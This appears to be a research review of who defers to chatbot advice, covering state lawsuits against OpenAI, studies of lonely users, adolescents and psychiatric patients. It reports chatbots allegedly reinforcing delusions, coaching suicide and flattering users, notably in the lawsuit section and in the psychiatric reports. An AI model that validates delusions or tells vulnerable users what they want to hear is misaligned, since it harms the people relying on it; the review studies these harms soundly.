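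The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), they accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws and say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that it then abuses this trust by reinforcing their delusions and giving them harmful advice. If the states are right, users defer to ChatGPT partly because of its design, and not only because of their own distress.

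OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The reply addresses the complaints about children more directly than those about adults in crisis.

These are allegations, and the complaints present the evidence that best supports them. The cases could still produce information that researchers rarely get. Courts can order a company to hand over internal records, which, together with a complete chat history, can show what the chatbot said over weeks or months, in what order, and whether the company's systems had detected the danger. That is far more than a survey respondent can remember or a single conversation in the Claude logs can show.

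But court cases can't show how common such harm is, because private suits over suicides cover only cases in which someone died, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Ajmani and colleagues cite an estimate that 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023. Chatbots are now so widely used that many people in that position will have talked to one, whether it helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

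The two kinds of case also raise different legal questions. Adam Raine's parents have to link ChatGPT's behavior to his death. The states' consumer protection claims concern whether OpenAI treated its customers unfairly or misled them about safety, which a court could decide without determining what caused any particular suicide. A settlement would leave both questions open. Even a finding that ChatGPT contributed to a death would not show that people in crisis defer to chatbots more than others do, because a trial about one person has no comparison group.

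## Isolated and lonely people

Some people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis have nobody else to talk to at the time. Many people who aren't in crisis are cut off from others too. They may live alone, feel lonely, or have nobody to ask about a particular problem, and these don't always occur together. A widow may live alone but talk to her daughters every day. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes loneliness as a mismatch between the social contact people want and what they get, so a married man may feel lonely too. An immigrant with plenty of friends may know nobody who understands the local tax rules.

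Isolation and loneliness could increase deference in different ways. People often check advice by asking a friend, so someone with nobody to ask may act on a chatbot's answer without checking it, even if they trust it no more than other people do. Lonely people may become attached to a chatbot that is friendly and always available. In the Claude logs, attachment was among the strongest correlates of users adopting a false belief or acting against their own values.

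People who live alone have fewer people around to notice a bad decision. This mainly makes their mistakes more harmful, but it could also keep them highly deferential to chatbots. A housemate who points out a chatbot's mistake gives the kind of feedback that helped students resist a consistently wrong chatbot in experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Loneliness could also make people more guarded. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites research suggesting that chronically lonely people may distrust others and be less motivated to engage with them. If that wariness extends to chatbots, the loneliest people might not be the most deferential.

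### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They divided participants into nine groups, which differed in how people communicated with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

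None of these outcomes differed reliably between the groups. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between voice and text, but the revised version from October does not. In all groups, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less.

The researchers randomized the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk. The trial therefore doesn't prove that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, since lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it can't show whether they became more or less lonely than they would have been without one.

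People who trusted the chatbot more, or who saw it as a potential friend, showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. However, people form these opinions partly while using a chatbot, so the opinions could result from heavy use as well as cause it. The first version of the paper also included an exploratory analysis of a trait that people bring with them, the tendency to become emotionally attached. Those with a stronger tendency were lonelier at the end.

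### Trials with a comparison group

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Talking to Replika had no clear overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Within the Replika group, people with a stronger desire for company or support tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships. These effects could be good or bad. Participants rated them on a scale where 4 was neutral, and the researchers used the distance from 4, so a harmful 2 and a helpful 6 received the same score. The finding therefore doesn't show whether people eager for company fared worse, or whether they were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice.

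UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly paired fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

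By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Both results could be right if the relief doesn't last. A chatbot may make someone feel better for an evening without giving them any more company the next day, whereas a fellow student can become a friend.

These trials suggest that a few minutes of conversation a day neither cures loneliness nor makes it noticeably worse within a few weeks. They can't show what happens to people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day over several years. Ten minutes a day is also too little to take much time away from friends.

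### Which comes first

The link between loneliness and heavy use has several possible explanations. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, chatbots may take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other, or both may happen and reinforce each other. Something else, such as depression or a move to a new city, could also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can help separate these explanations, because a cause has to come before its effect.

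Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a loss of connection.

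One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a stable measure responds slowly, so it could miss a small effect of chatbot use. Another is that talking to a chatbot changes how people see their situation. One user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a companion chatbot that they hadn't realized how lonely they felt until they started talking to it. A conversation like that could change how someone answers a question about loneliness without reducing their contact with other people. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

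*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at whether chatbots take the place of people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use chatbots more for companionship by the second survey, even after accounting for how much they had used them that way at first. Some people may therefore come to use chatbots for companionship without having set out to do so.

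In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose closest friends have moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all for the same reason. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later once the analysis accounted for initial well-being and later use.

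The displacement effect, even if real, would also be very small. In the model, a person whose use was one standard deviation more intense would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact with people. The part of the link between use and well-being that reduced contact does not explain is about three times as large (0.06), though too uncertain to rule out zero (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

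An earlier survey by the same Stanford group comes closest to looking at isolated people specifically. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether the companions lowered users' well-being or whether people who already felt worse were more likely to seek their support.

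The evidence that isolation leads people to chatbots is somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots isolate them. The first effect appears in Folk and Dunn's more stable measure and matches the reasons companion users give. Heavier use would expose lonely people to more bad advice, even if they follow it no more readily than others.

### Emotional deference to companions

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in people's messages to their companion chatbots. Users of Character.AI and Replika had donated their chat histories for an earlier study. After removing conversations that were pure role-play, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 English-speaking adults aged 18 to 76. Three to five people read each transcript and labeled every message for 14 kinds of behavior and 35 kinds of harm, and the researchers kept only the labels that a majority supported.

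One of the 14 behaviors was "emotional deference", which means giving the AI real authority over an emotionally important matter, such as letting it decide whether a feeling is justified, make a consequential personal judgment or guide a high-stakes message. This is narrower than deference in general because it excludes practical questions, and it doesn't require the user to act on the answer. A separate label, "parasocial trust", covered treating the AI's personal advice as credible, either by asking for it or by following it.

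Emotional deference appeared in 87 messages across 13 of the 114 transcripts, and parasocial trust in 201 messages across 22. At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63% of transcripts but in 10% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained about 60% of the messages that showed any of these behaviors, so most of the behavior came from a few intense relationships.

Harm was much rarer, appearing in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The researchers counted an emotion or consequence as harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI, so distress about a breakup did not count unless the chatbot had caused it or made it worse. Some of the harm was mild, such as irritation with a chatbot that had misjudged a joke.

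Emotional deference coincided with harm 20 times, most often with "dependency" (six times). These two labels overlap partly by definition, since dependency includes relying on the AI for guidance and decisions. One message could receive several harm labels, so the 20 pairings may represent fewer than 20 harmful messages out of 87. The study can't show that deference caused the harm, and it missed any harm that users didn't mention to the chatbot.

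The transcripts show how deference and isolation can combine. One woman asked her AI companion for guidance about her boyfriend and told it she would hold it responsible if they broke up and everything went badly. She also said she was sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as if she had nobody else to turn to. Another woman's companion encouraged her to see a therapist, but she couldn't afford one, so the advice was of little use to her.

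The researchers then tested whether three open-source language models could detect the same behaviors. They scored each detector using F1, a measure that is high only when a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one version of the detector met their standard, and the best score for emotional deference was 0.93 out of 1. But they tried many versions on the same data and reported the best, which inflates the scores.

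The tests were also easier than real use, because one in five test messages showed emotional deference, compared with only 87 of 12,726 user messages in the full collection. If the best detector caught 93% of true cases in the test and was right about 93% of the messages it flagged, it would have wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 81 messages in the full collection and wrongly flag about 220. The number of false alarms might be lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult examples in the test. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the scores don't show how precise the detectors would be in practice.

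All the detectors missed all five cases of the behavior most relevant to isolation, in which users say that the AI has reduced their need to talk to other people. Five cases are too few to show much about how well a detector could do with more examples. The detectors also missed the single case of someone returning compulsively. Both behaviors may be easier to spot from patterns of use or by asking people about their lives than from the wording of a message.

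### Dependence among young adults

People who don't use a chatbot for company can still stop consulting other people. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed they were dependent on chatbots, but only five of the 74 gave companionship-related reasons for using them.

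Frequency of use distinguished the two groups better than session length. Participants who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and were more likely to say that their use had increased a lot. Session length did not meet the study's criteria for a difference between the groups, but those criteria required a large effect, so a weaker link is possible. Some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, but someone who consults a chatbot for two minutes before every decision would not get that warning.

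The participants also completed questionnaires based on existing scales of AI dependence. Even those who called themselves dependent tended to disagree with the scales' statements. On a four-point scale, their median response to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2, compared with 1 for the others. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which borrow heavily from research on addiction, do not capture dependence as young adults experience it.

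Another reading is that these young adults use "dependent" for something milder than the scales are meant to detect. Those who felt more dependent agreed more with several of the statements, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The scales and the participants' own reports therefore broadly match on who is more dependent, and differ mainly in how much dependence counts as a problem.

Participants' descriptions of dependence are closer to deference than the scales are. They associated dependence with using chatbots constantly, saving effort, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional problems. One felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Others described people they knew, including someone who asked a chatbot to plan their children's daily routine and bedtimes. One thought relationships suffered because people were "consulting people less". If so, heavy users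 might hear fewer competing opinions even when they have plenty of friends to ask. But these are impressions from a single questionnaire, and the study didn't check whether anyone had followed bad advice.

### Whether lonely people follow more advice

None of these studies measured whether lonely people follow a chatbot's advice more often than others do. Fang and colleagues, Folk and Dunn, and Zhang and colleagues measured outcomes such as use, attachment and well-being. Nguyen and colleagues looked for deference but did not compare lonely users with others. The main results of the five-day study, in which people ended up more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend for advice, do not include that comparison either.

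This gap would be easier to fill than the one for people in crisis. Researchers could ask participants about loneliness, living arrangements and whom they can turn to for advice, then give them harmless puzzles and a chatbot set up to give some wrong answers. A random half of the participants could discuss each answer with a friend before deciding. If having nobody to ask raises deference, the discussion should help people reject wrong answers whether or not they feel lonely. If attachment to the chatbot is the cause, lonely people should still follow more wrong answers than others after talking to a friend, at least when they have used the chatbot for months.

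## Adolescents

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot and 28% used one every day. Adults often worry that teenagers will believe whatever chatbots tell them, but the best data on teenagers cover how many ask chatbots for advice, not how many defer to it.

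### How many ask about their mental health

Estimates of the share of young people who use AI for mental health support range from under 3% to over a third. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans in November 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,058 people answered a similar question about nine months earlier. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a questionnaire that students in England filled in at school. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports a survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers. *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a survey by researchers at Rutgers and Harvard.

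| Survey | Ages and country | What people said they had used a chatbot for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Mostly 11 to 18, England | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| McBain and colleagues, early 2025 | 12 to 21, US | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous, ever | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, late 2025 | 12 to 21, US | Mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, ever | 19.2% |
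| Youth Endowment Fund | 13 to 17, England and Wales | Mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Wong | 18 to 24, US | Mental health support, ever | 34.1% |

Among surveys of teenagers, the two from England differ most, although both asked about the past year. Age explains little of the difference. Over half of the students in the school survey were roughly 11 to 14, but even if none of them had used a chatbot for support, only about 6% of the older students would have done so.

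The framing of the question probably matters more. The school survey asked students what mental health support they had accessed, and listed chatbots among options from information websites to specialist clinics. A girl who asks ChatGPT whether her friends are angry with her may not think of that as accessing mental health support. She would be more likely to say yes to the American question, which asks about advice when she feels sad or nervous. Okechukwu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may give a lower figure. Dolan (2026) notes in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that only 27% of students in an earlier round of the same survey reported any mental health support, even though help from friends and family counted.

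The school sample has other limits. Most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and they chose to take part. About a quarter of the students who agreed to participate stopped before they reached the question about chatbots. The survey also ended in May 2025, so its figure may be out of date.

The American figures depend heavily on age. In the later survey, almost one in five respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, which implies about 16% among those aged 12 to 17, so the overall figure overstates use among minors. The 34.1% in the Rutgers and Harvard survey covers only adults.

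Use seems to have grown quickly among minors. The same calculation for the earlier American survey gives about 8% of those aged 12 to 17. Their share therefore roughly doubled in nine months, while the share among 18- to 21-year-olds rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. But the second survey added "stressed" to the list of feelings and drew on one panel instead of two, which could account for some of the increase. The growth was also in occasional use, since between 8% and 9% of all respondents in both surveys asked for such advice at least once a month.

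News reports can add confusion by changing the group a percentage refers to. The research organization Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24 in late 2025. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) gives the share who turn to AI for mental health as 12% of young people in its headline and 12% of "all users" in its text. According to WCBM's *Youth and AI*, it was 12% of those who had struggled with their mental health, about half of the sample. On that reading, the figure for all young people would be closer to 6%.

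A 2026 review that Dolan cites found published estimates of the share of AI users who use chatbots for mental health support ranging from 3% to 70%, and attributed the spread to inconsistent definitions. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that the review's own estimate was about 27%. A reasonable estimate is that one in six American minors had ever asked a chatbot for help with a bad mood by late 2025. Far fewer would say they use one as mental health care.

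### Who asks, and whom else they ask

In the later American survey, girls and young women had about twice the odds of asking for mental health advice as boys and young men. In England, students were more likely to use chatbots for support if they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, had harmed themselves or often felt lonely. Students from minority ethnic groups, transgender students and those who often went without enough food also used them more. The Youth Endowment Fund found higher use among teenagers who had been victims of serious violence (38%) or had committed it (44%) than among those with no experience of it (23%).

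Older students show a similar pattern. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) describes a University of Bath study in which those with the lowest well-being were the most likely to rely on chatbots. The young people who ask for the most advice are therefore often the most vulnerable to bad advice.

At least in England, students mostly use chatbots alongside human help rather than in place of it. Of the 662 students who had used a chatbot for support, all but 52 (92.1%) had also had some other kind of support, and 46.1% had used health or social care services. Parents and friends remained the most common source of help for students in general, according to *OxWell 2025* (2026), the school survey's summary report. But the framing that lowered the count of chatbot users may also have raised the share with other help, because students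 who think of a chatbot as mental health support are probably the ones who have looked for support elsewhere.

The American data are less reassuring. About 28% of people who had recently discussed their mental health with a clinician had also asked a chatbot about it, compared with about 17% of everyone else. But most young people don't see a clinician about their mental health, so around 70% of those who had asked a chatbot had not seen a clinician about it in the previous six months. Some of them may have had help from friends or family, which the survey did not cover.

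People who have other support may also keep the chatbot's advice to themselves. In the same survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot about their mental health had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. A mother can't correct advice she doesn't know her son received, so in this respect a teenager with a supportive family may be in the same position as an isolated adult.

Young people's opinions of the advice are hard to compare because the surveys offered different answers. In the United States, 91.7% called it helpful, but 66.7% called it only "somewhat helpful". The English students could choose only "helpful" (55.9%), "unhelpful" (12.8%) or neither. McBain and colleagues also warn that users may find a chatbot helpful because it flatters them. One young person in the Surgo survey told researchers, "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear," according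 to MindSite News.

### A chatbot that talks like a friend

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether adolescents prefer a chatbot that pretends to care about them or one that supports them without pretending. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13, and half were boys. Nearly all had used a chatbot, and 58% had used a companion app such as Character.AI.

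Each participant read two conversations of about 175 words, in random order. In both, a student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to talk to the classmates. In the "relational" version, the chatbot talked like a friend. It said that it cared and was proud of the student, and it told them, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the "transparent" version, the chatbot was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings, and talked about what students in general experience.

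Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference, 66.8% chose the friend-like chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Another 27 didn't want to talk to either. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the friend-like chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. Parents were choosing for their child and may have been more cautious than they would be for themselves, so this modest gap between the generations doesn't show that adults are less drawn to friendly chatbots.

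The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Friend-like | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but smaller than any other in the table. The study measured trust with a single question, whether the adolescent could trust the chatbot. Kim and colleagues list likability, human-likeness and closeness as results that held up after accounting for earlier AI use and psychiatric diagnoses, but they do not list trust.

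Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful is doubtful. They base it on the difference in helpfulness ratings not being significant (p = 0.08), but the gap was 0.41 points, larger than the gap in trust, and would be very unlikely to arise by chance with this many participants. The test adjusted for background traits, which can distort a comparison between two ratings by the same person. If adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot higher on everything, the extra trust may simply be part of a better general impression.

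Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot tended to have weaker relationships and more distress. Most of the scales that Kim and colleagues used have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference population. Parents rated family relationships lower in the group that preferred the friend-like chatbot (an average of 46.6) than in the group that preferred the transparent one (51.9). The adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot also reported more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9) and more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6). Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depression did not clearly differ, and the result for social isolation was borderline.

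Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had about average anxiety, so these averages don't describe a troubled group. Those who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, but there were only about 35 of them, and a few unusual families could have shifted their averages. Because two thirds of the adolescents preferred the friend-like chatbot, that preference would be a poor way to identify the vulnerable ones.

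Kim and colleagues measured adolescents' reactions to someone else's conversation with each chatbot. Both chatbots gave sensible advice, but the study did not ask whether the adolescents would follow it. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, adults were more likely to agree with a warm chatbot's wrong answers, so friendly language could have a similar effect on adolescents. Parents in Kim and colleagues' study also rated both chatbots, but the published analysis covers only the adolescents' ratings, so it doesn't show whether parents or adolescents trusted the friend-like chatbot more.

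### How children learn whom to trust

Children begin to judge their sources well before adolescence. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris had young children watch two people name familiar objects. One person was always right, and the other made mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to believe the person who had been right before, but three-year-olds did not.

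Pasquini and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers monitor the relative accuracy of informants*, made the task harder by letting both people make mistakes. Four-year-olds still preferred the more accurate person when one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only if that person had made no mistakes. So by age four, children can keep a rough count of someone's mistakes.

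That skill depends on noticing the mistakes. The children in these experiments already knew what a ball was, whereas a teenager usually asks a chatbot about something they don't know. The chatbot may also have been right about homework for months, which gives the teenager little practice at catching its errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, university students were more likely to accept a chatbot's first mistake after a run of right answers. A teenager who trusts a chatbot because of its good record is correctly using the same rule as the four-year-olds, but would be wrong to assume that a good record in algebra carries over to friendships or dieting.

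Kim and colleagues cite research showing that young adolescents are highly sensitive to how their peers judge them. *Social influence on risk perception during adolescence*, by Knoll and colleagues (2015), reports the experiment most relevant to advice, which resembles the judge-advisor experiments. Visitors to a museum in London, aged 8 to 59, rated how risky everyday situations were, saw a rating that supposedly came from teenagers or adults, and then rated the situations again. People of all ages moved toward the rating they saw, but younger people moved further. Most age groups gave more weight to the adults' ratings, and only those aged 12 to 14 gave more weight to the teenagers'.

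This is the best reason to expect that adolescents are easier to influence than adults, but it's unclear how it applies to chatbots. A chatbot might influence a 13-year-old much more if it talks like a classmate than if it talks like a textbook. The preference for the friend-like chatbot fits this idea, but the study that found it didn't test whether the chatbot could change anyone's mind.

Adolescents respond strongly to rewards, especially around friends. In a 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg, participants took more risks in a driving game and other tasks when peers were present, and the effect was stronger in teenagers and students than in older adults. Praise from a chatbot could act as a similar reward. But because the conversation is private, a boy deciding whether to accept a dare might think more clearly when discussing it with a chatbot than when his friends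 are watching.

Strong feelings affect adolescents' judgment more than their ability to reason. Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested over 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Scores on memory and reasoning tests reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint and related abilities kept maturing past 18. A 16-year-old might therefore check a chatbot's answer about chemistry as carefully as an adult would, but act more hastily on its advice after a breakup. Experiments that use puzzles in a calm setting would not detect this difference.

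### Wrong advice from a machine

To find out whether teenagers defer more than adults, researchers would need to give both groups the same wrong advice from the same chatbot. Neither the surveys nor the experiment on friend-like chatbots did this.

An experiment with children and robots is fairly close to a test of whether adolescents defer to chatbots. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, a task that is easy alone. Participants sat with three small humanoid robots that sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Children aged 7 to 9 got 87% of the answers right alone and 75% with the robots, and about three quarters of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. The robots did not sway adults, though adults did conform when other people gave the wrong answers.

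The children could see the right answer, so their deference was not simply due to a lack of knowledge. The result is clear evidence that a machine can influence children in a situation where it doesn't influence adults. But 9-year-olds differ from 15-year-olds, and three robots answering aloud create a social pressure that a text chatbot does not. The adults' resistance to the robots also doesn't extend to chatbots in general, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed.

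The nutrition experiment by Mei and colleagues included teenagers and wrong answers from ChatGPT, but its results on age cover who consults AI, not who believes its wrong answers. The UK trial of personal advice included only adults. Its younger participants followed slightly more of the advice, but this is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old would behave.

The claim that teenagers defer to chatbots more than adults do therefore rests mostly on teenagers' preferences and use of chatbots, with some indirect support from research on peers and robots. Teenagers would be a concern even if they didn't defer more, because those who ask chatbots about their mental health are more distressed than average, and most tell nobody. Teenagers also have less experience to judge answers against, so a 14-year-old as skeptical as her father would still catch fewer mistakes in a chatbot's advice about diet pills.

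## People with psychiatric conditions

Psychiatric conditions affect judgment in different and sometimes opposite ways, so there is little reason to expect everyone who has one to defer to chatbot advice to the same degree. Mania can make people overconfident, and someone with a delusion may be certain of something false. Depression can make people distrust their own judgment, and someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep doubting something true.

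Most of the research concerns psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations. Even on psychosis, there is little evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles. Only seven focused on psychosis or delusions, and those were mostly theoretical. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of Germans seeking psychotherapy, notes that there are hardly any estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health.

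### Young adults at risk of psychosis

Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Participants answered 21 screening questions about unusual experiences that can precede a psychotic illness, and rated how much the experiences distressed them. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to be classed as at elevated risk of psychosis.

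The cutoff is loose. About 28% of the whole sample exceeded it, far more than will ever develop a psychotic illness. A high score means only that a clinician who examines the person more closely is more likely to find a real risk.

People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more often and saw it differently.

| Share of AI users who | Elevated risk | Low risk |
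|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| See an AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| See an AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Say AI gives them facts about others' plans to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Say AI helps them understand secret messages meant only for them | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| Say AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |

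The difference in session length could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it among the findings. Milton and colleagues likewise found that young adults who felt dependent on chatbots differed from others more in how often they used them than in how long. Among the motives for using AI, emotional support correlated most strongly with psychosis risk (0.33). Getting tasks done (0.15) and learning (0.14) correlated much more weakly.

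The last three rows of the table come from a set of 16 statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The elevated-risk group's total score was 0.84 standard deviations higher than the low-risk group's, a large difference by the usual conventions, but its average rating per statement was only about 2.3, compared with 1.6. Most people at elevated risk did not report these experiences, but a substantial minority did.

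Buck and Maheux questioned participants only once, so they can't tell whether AI use made unusual beliefs worse, whether people with such beliefs turned to AI, or whether something else, such as loneliness, led to both. Part of the difference also arises because the questionnaires overlap. A person who suspects that others are plotting against him will score high on the screening questions and will probably suspect that AI is part of the plot.

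The survey also doesn't show what the chatbots wrote. If a participant said that AI had supplied facts about a plot, the chatbot may have confirmed her fears, or she may have read a threat into a harmless reply. In the first case she might be deferring to the chatbot, but in the second she is using its reply to support a belief of her own.

### Danish psychiatric records

Clinical records cover people with diagnosed illnesses and don't depend on anyone volunteering for a study. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" or a misspelling of either appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients.

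Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 cases), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The other 16 cases fell into seven categories, including mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety, each with fewer than five cases.

The 38 cases found among 54,000 psychiatric patients, or 0.07%, can't be taken as the total number harmed by chatbots. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so nobody knows how many of the patients used one, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or Gemini. Søren Østergaard, who led the research, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the cases are only "the tip of the iceberg". Dividing the 38 by the 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots wouldn't give a reliable rate of harm among users either,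 because staff are probably more likely to write down use that worries them.

The records don't establish a cause either, since nobody knows how these patients would have fared without chatbots. The criteria for harm included cases in which a chatbot was the subject of a delusion, and a patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on him might otherwise have believed something similar about his phone.

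In the notes, Olsen and colleagues also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. The researchers did not check whether any of these patients got better. Østergaard nonetheless told Aarhus University that chatbots are risky for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That may be sensible advice given the stakes, but it goes beyond what the records show.

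### People who reported harm

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports of apparent harm from chatbots sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About half came from the people affected and half from their relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

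An earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder was mentioned in 5.9% of the reports, but this figure is probably too low because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 8.4% had a psychotic disorder and 54.7% had some psychiatric diagnosis. A safety measure aimed only at people with known psychosis would still have missed most of them.

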